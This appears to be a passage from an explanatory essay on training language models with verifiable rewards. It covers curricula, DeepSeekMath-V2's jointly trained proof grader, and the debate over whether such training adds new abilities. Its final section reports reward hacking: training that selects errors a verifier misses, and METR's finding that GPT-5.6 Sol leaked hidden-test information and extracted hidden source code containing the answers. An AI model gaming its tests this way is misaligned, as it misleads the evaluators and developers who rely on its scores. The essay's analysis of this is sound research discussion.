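Another way to avoid empty groups is to choose problems the model can sometimes solve. At *p* = 0.1, about 81% of groups of 16 contain a success, compared with 1.6% at *p* = 0.001. A curriculum begins with such problems and moves to harder ones as the model improves.

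In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a curriculum on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they sorted the problems by how many samples it needed to get its first correct answer, up to 256. They then trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, and then ran ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated this process three times.

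On three sets of mathematics problems, a curriculum that included a teacher's solutions raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary training on pass or fail lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions may have supplied methods that the model would never have found, so the gain doesn't show how well a curriculum would work with only pass-or-fail results.

### Training a proof writer and its grader together

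Proofs in ordinary language have no test suite, so training on them needs a model grader. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader together with the model that writes the proofs. Mathematicians first marked a sample of model-written proofs on a three-point scale: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error or gap. The grader received a higher reward the closer its mark was to the mathematicians' mark.

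A grader could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark and inventing the faults that justified it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults were real, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score. The average quality of the first grader's reports, as judged by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks were no less accurate.

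The proof writer has to assess its own work as well. Its reward is

0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × score for the self-assessment

The self-assessment scores well only if its mark matches the grader's and the faults it lists are real. The table shows the reward in five cases.

| Grader's mark | Writer's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accurate | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Accurate | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims a perfect proof | At most 0.50 |
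| 0 | Accurate | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims a perfect proof | 0 |

Admitting a fatal error therefore earns more reward than bluffing. The scheme also gives partial credit, since a proof with a minor error earns more than half of the full reward. But the 0.5 depends on the proof's logic, so it should be a better measure of how far the answer is from correct than a count of passed tests.

As the writer improves, its errors become harder to spot, so the grader needs new training examples. The grader writes many independent reports on each new proof, and further checks determine which reported faults are real. If enough reports at the lowest mark pass these checks, the proof receives that mark. If no report contains a real fault, the proof receives a 1. Other proofs go to human experts or are left out of the training set. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human marking.

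The method fails when every report misses an error in a proof. The proof then enters the training set as correct, and the next grader learns to accept it. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic marks agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they don't give a figure.

For its hardest tests, the finished model started with 64 proofs per problem and wrote 64 assessments of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 assessments. Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs.

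| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of marks |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam, and the best human score was 90. Each problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others it usually identified real faults in its own work. These results come from both the training and a very large search, so they don't show how much the training contributed. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in single attempts at 91 easier problems, but its own grader marked those attempts.

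### New abilities or better odds

Training on pass or fail clearly makes correct answers more frequent. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by drawing up to hundreds of samples per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one sample, but the original models overtook them as the number of samples grew. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 samples.

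An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

On problem B, all 16 of the original model's attempts fail in 72% of groups, so B contributes few useful updates. Updates from problem A change parameters that B also depends on, and can make correct answers to B even rarer.

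The mathematics tests checked only final answers, so lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The trained models' solutions were also already fairly likely under the original models. They concluded that this training concentrates probability on answers the model could already reach, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

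*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding final answers also improves the reasoning behind them. Suppose correct reasoning gives the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning with probability β. If α is greater than β, answers with correct reasoning have a positive advantage on average, so training makes such reasoning more common.

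Under the theorem, training can still reward a lot of faulty reasoning along the way. If 20% of samples reason correctly, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, then 57% of the rewarded samples contain faulty reasoning. The theorem also doesn't address Yue and colleagues' main claim, because a model can reason correctly more often without solving any new problems.

The 2026 replies accept that standard training often fails to improve pass@k at large *k*, and try to change this. Cai and colleagues used a curriculum and a teacher. MaxRL needs no teacher, which makes it the more direct challenge. On two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it improved pass@k over the original in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, while GRPO reduced it at large *k*. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that GRPO's extra weight on very easy problems may contribute to this reduction.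 If so, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed comes partly from how GRPO weights problems, and training on verdicts need not cause it.

Pass@256 can't fully separate new abilities from a higher success rate on problems the model could already solve. If training raises *p* from 0.0001 to 0.05, pass@256 rises from 2.5% to almost 100%. The original model could reach the answer, but only about once in 10,000 attempts, so most people would call the improvement a new ability. These experiments also used fairly small models, and developers of leading models may train for much longer on more varied problems.

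Making correct outputs more likely may be enough to fix near misses. If a model already writes a correct proof in one sample out of 20 and near misses in the other 19, moving probability from the near misses to the correct proof solves the problem. This is not enough for a theorem that the model never proves.

### Errors that training selects

Everything so far assumes that the verifier is right. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, 72% contain errors that the verifier catches, and 8% contain errors that it always misses, so its false acceptance rate is 10%. If training removes every answer the verifier rejects and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, 71% of the model's answers will be correct and 29% will contain errors that the verifier misses.

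The verifier now accepts every answer. Its false acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 100%, though the verifier itself hasn't changed, because training has left only the errors it can't detect. Every answer scores 1, so further training has no signal to correct these errors.

The outcome can be worse if one trick works on many problems. Correct programs differ from problem to problem, but a program that prints "0" can earn the same partial reward on almost all of them, so every group pushes the model in the same direction. Models may box a final answer in proof problems for a similar reason, if their original reward depended only on the boxed answer.

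More capable models can attack the verifier. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

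Sol's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR thought Sol was not much more capable than other leading models.

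The lowest estimate is too high if METR missed some of the cheating, because those attempts count as successes, and too low if Sol could have solved some of the tasks honestly.

METR doesn't trace the cheating to any particular part of Sol's training, and says that prompts and task wording can also affect how often models cheat. But a training process that rewarded only passing the tests would have given these exploits full reward. A developer who trained on METR's scores would have to catch each exploit first, and training would still select for the exploits that nobody caught.
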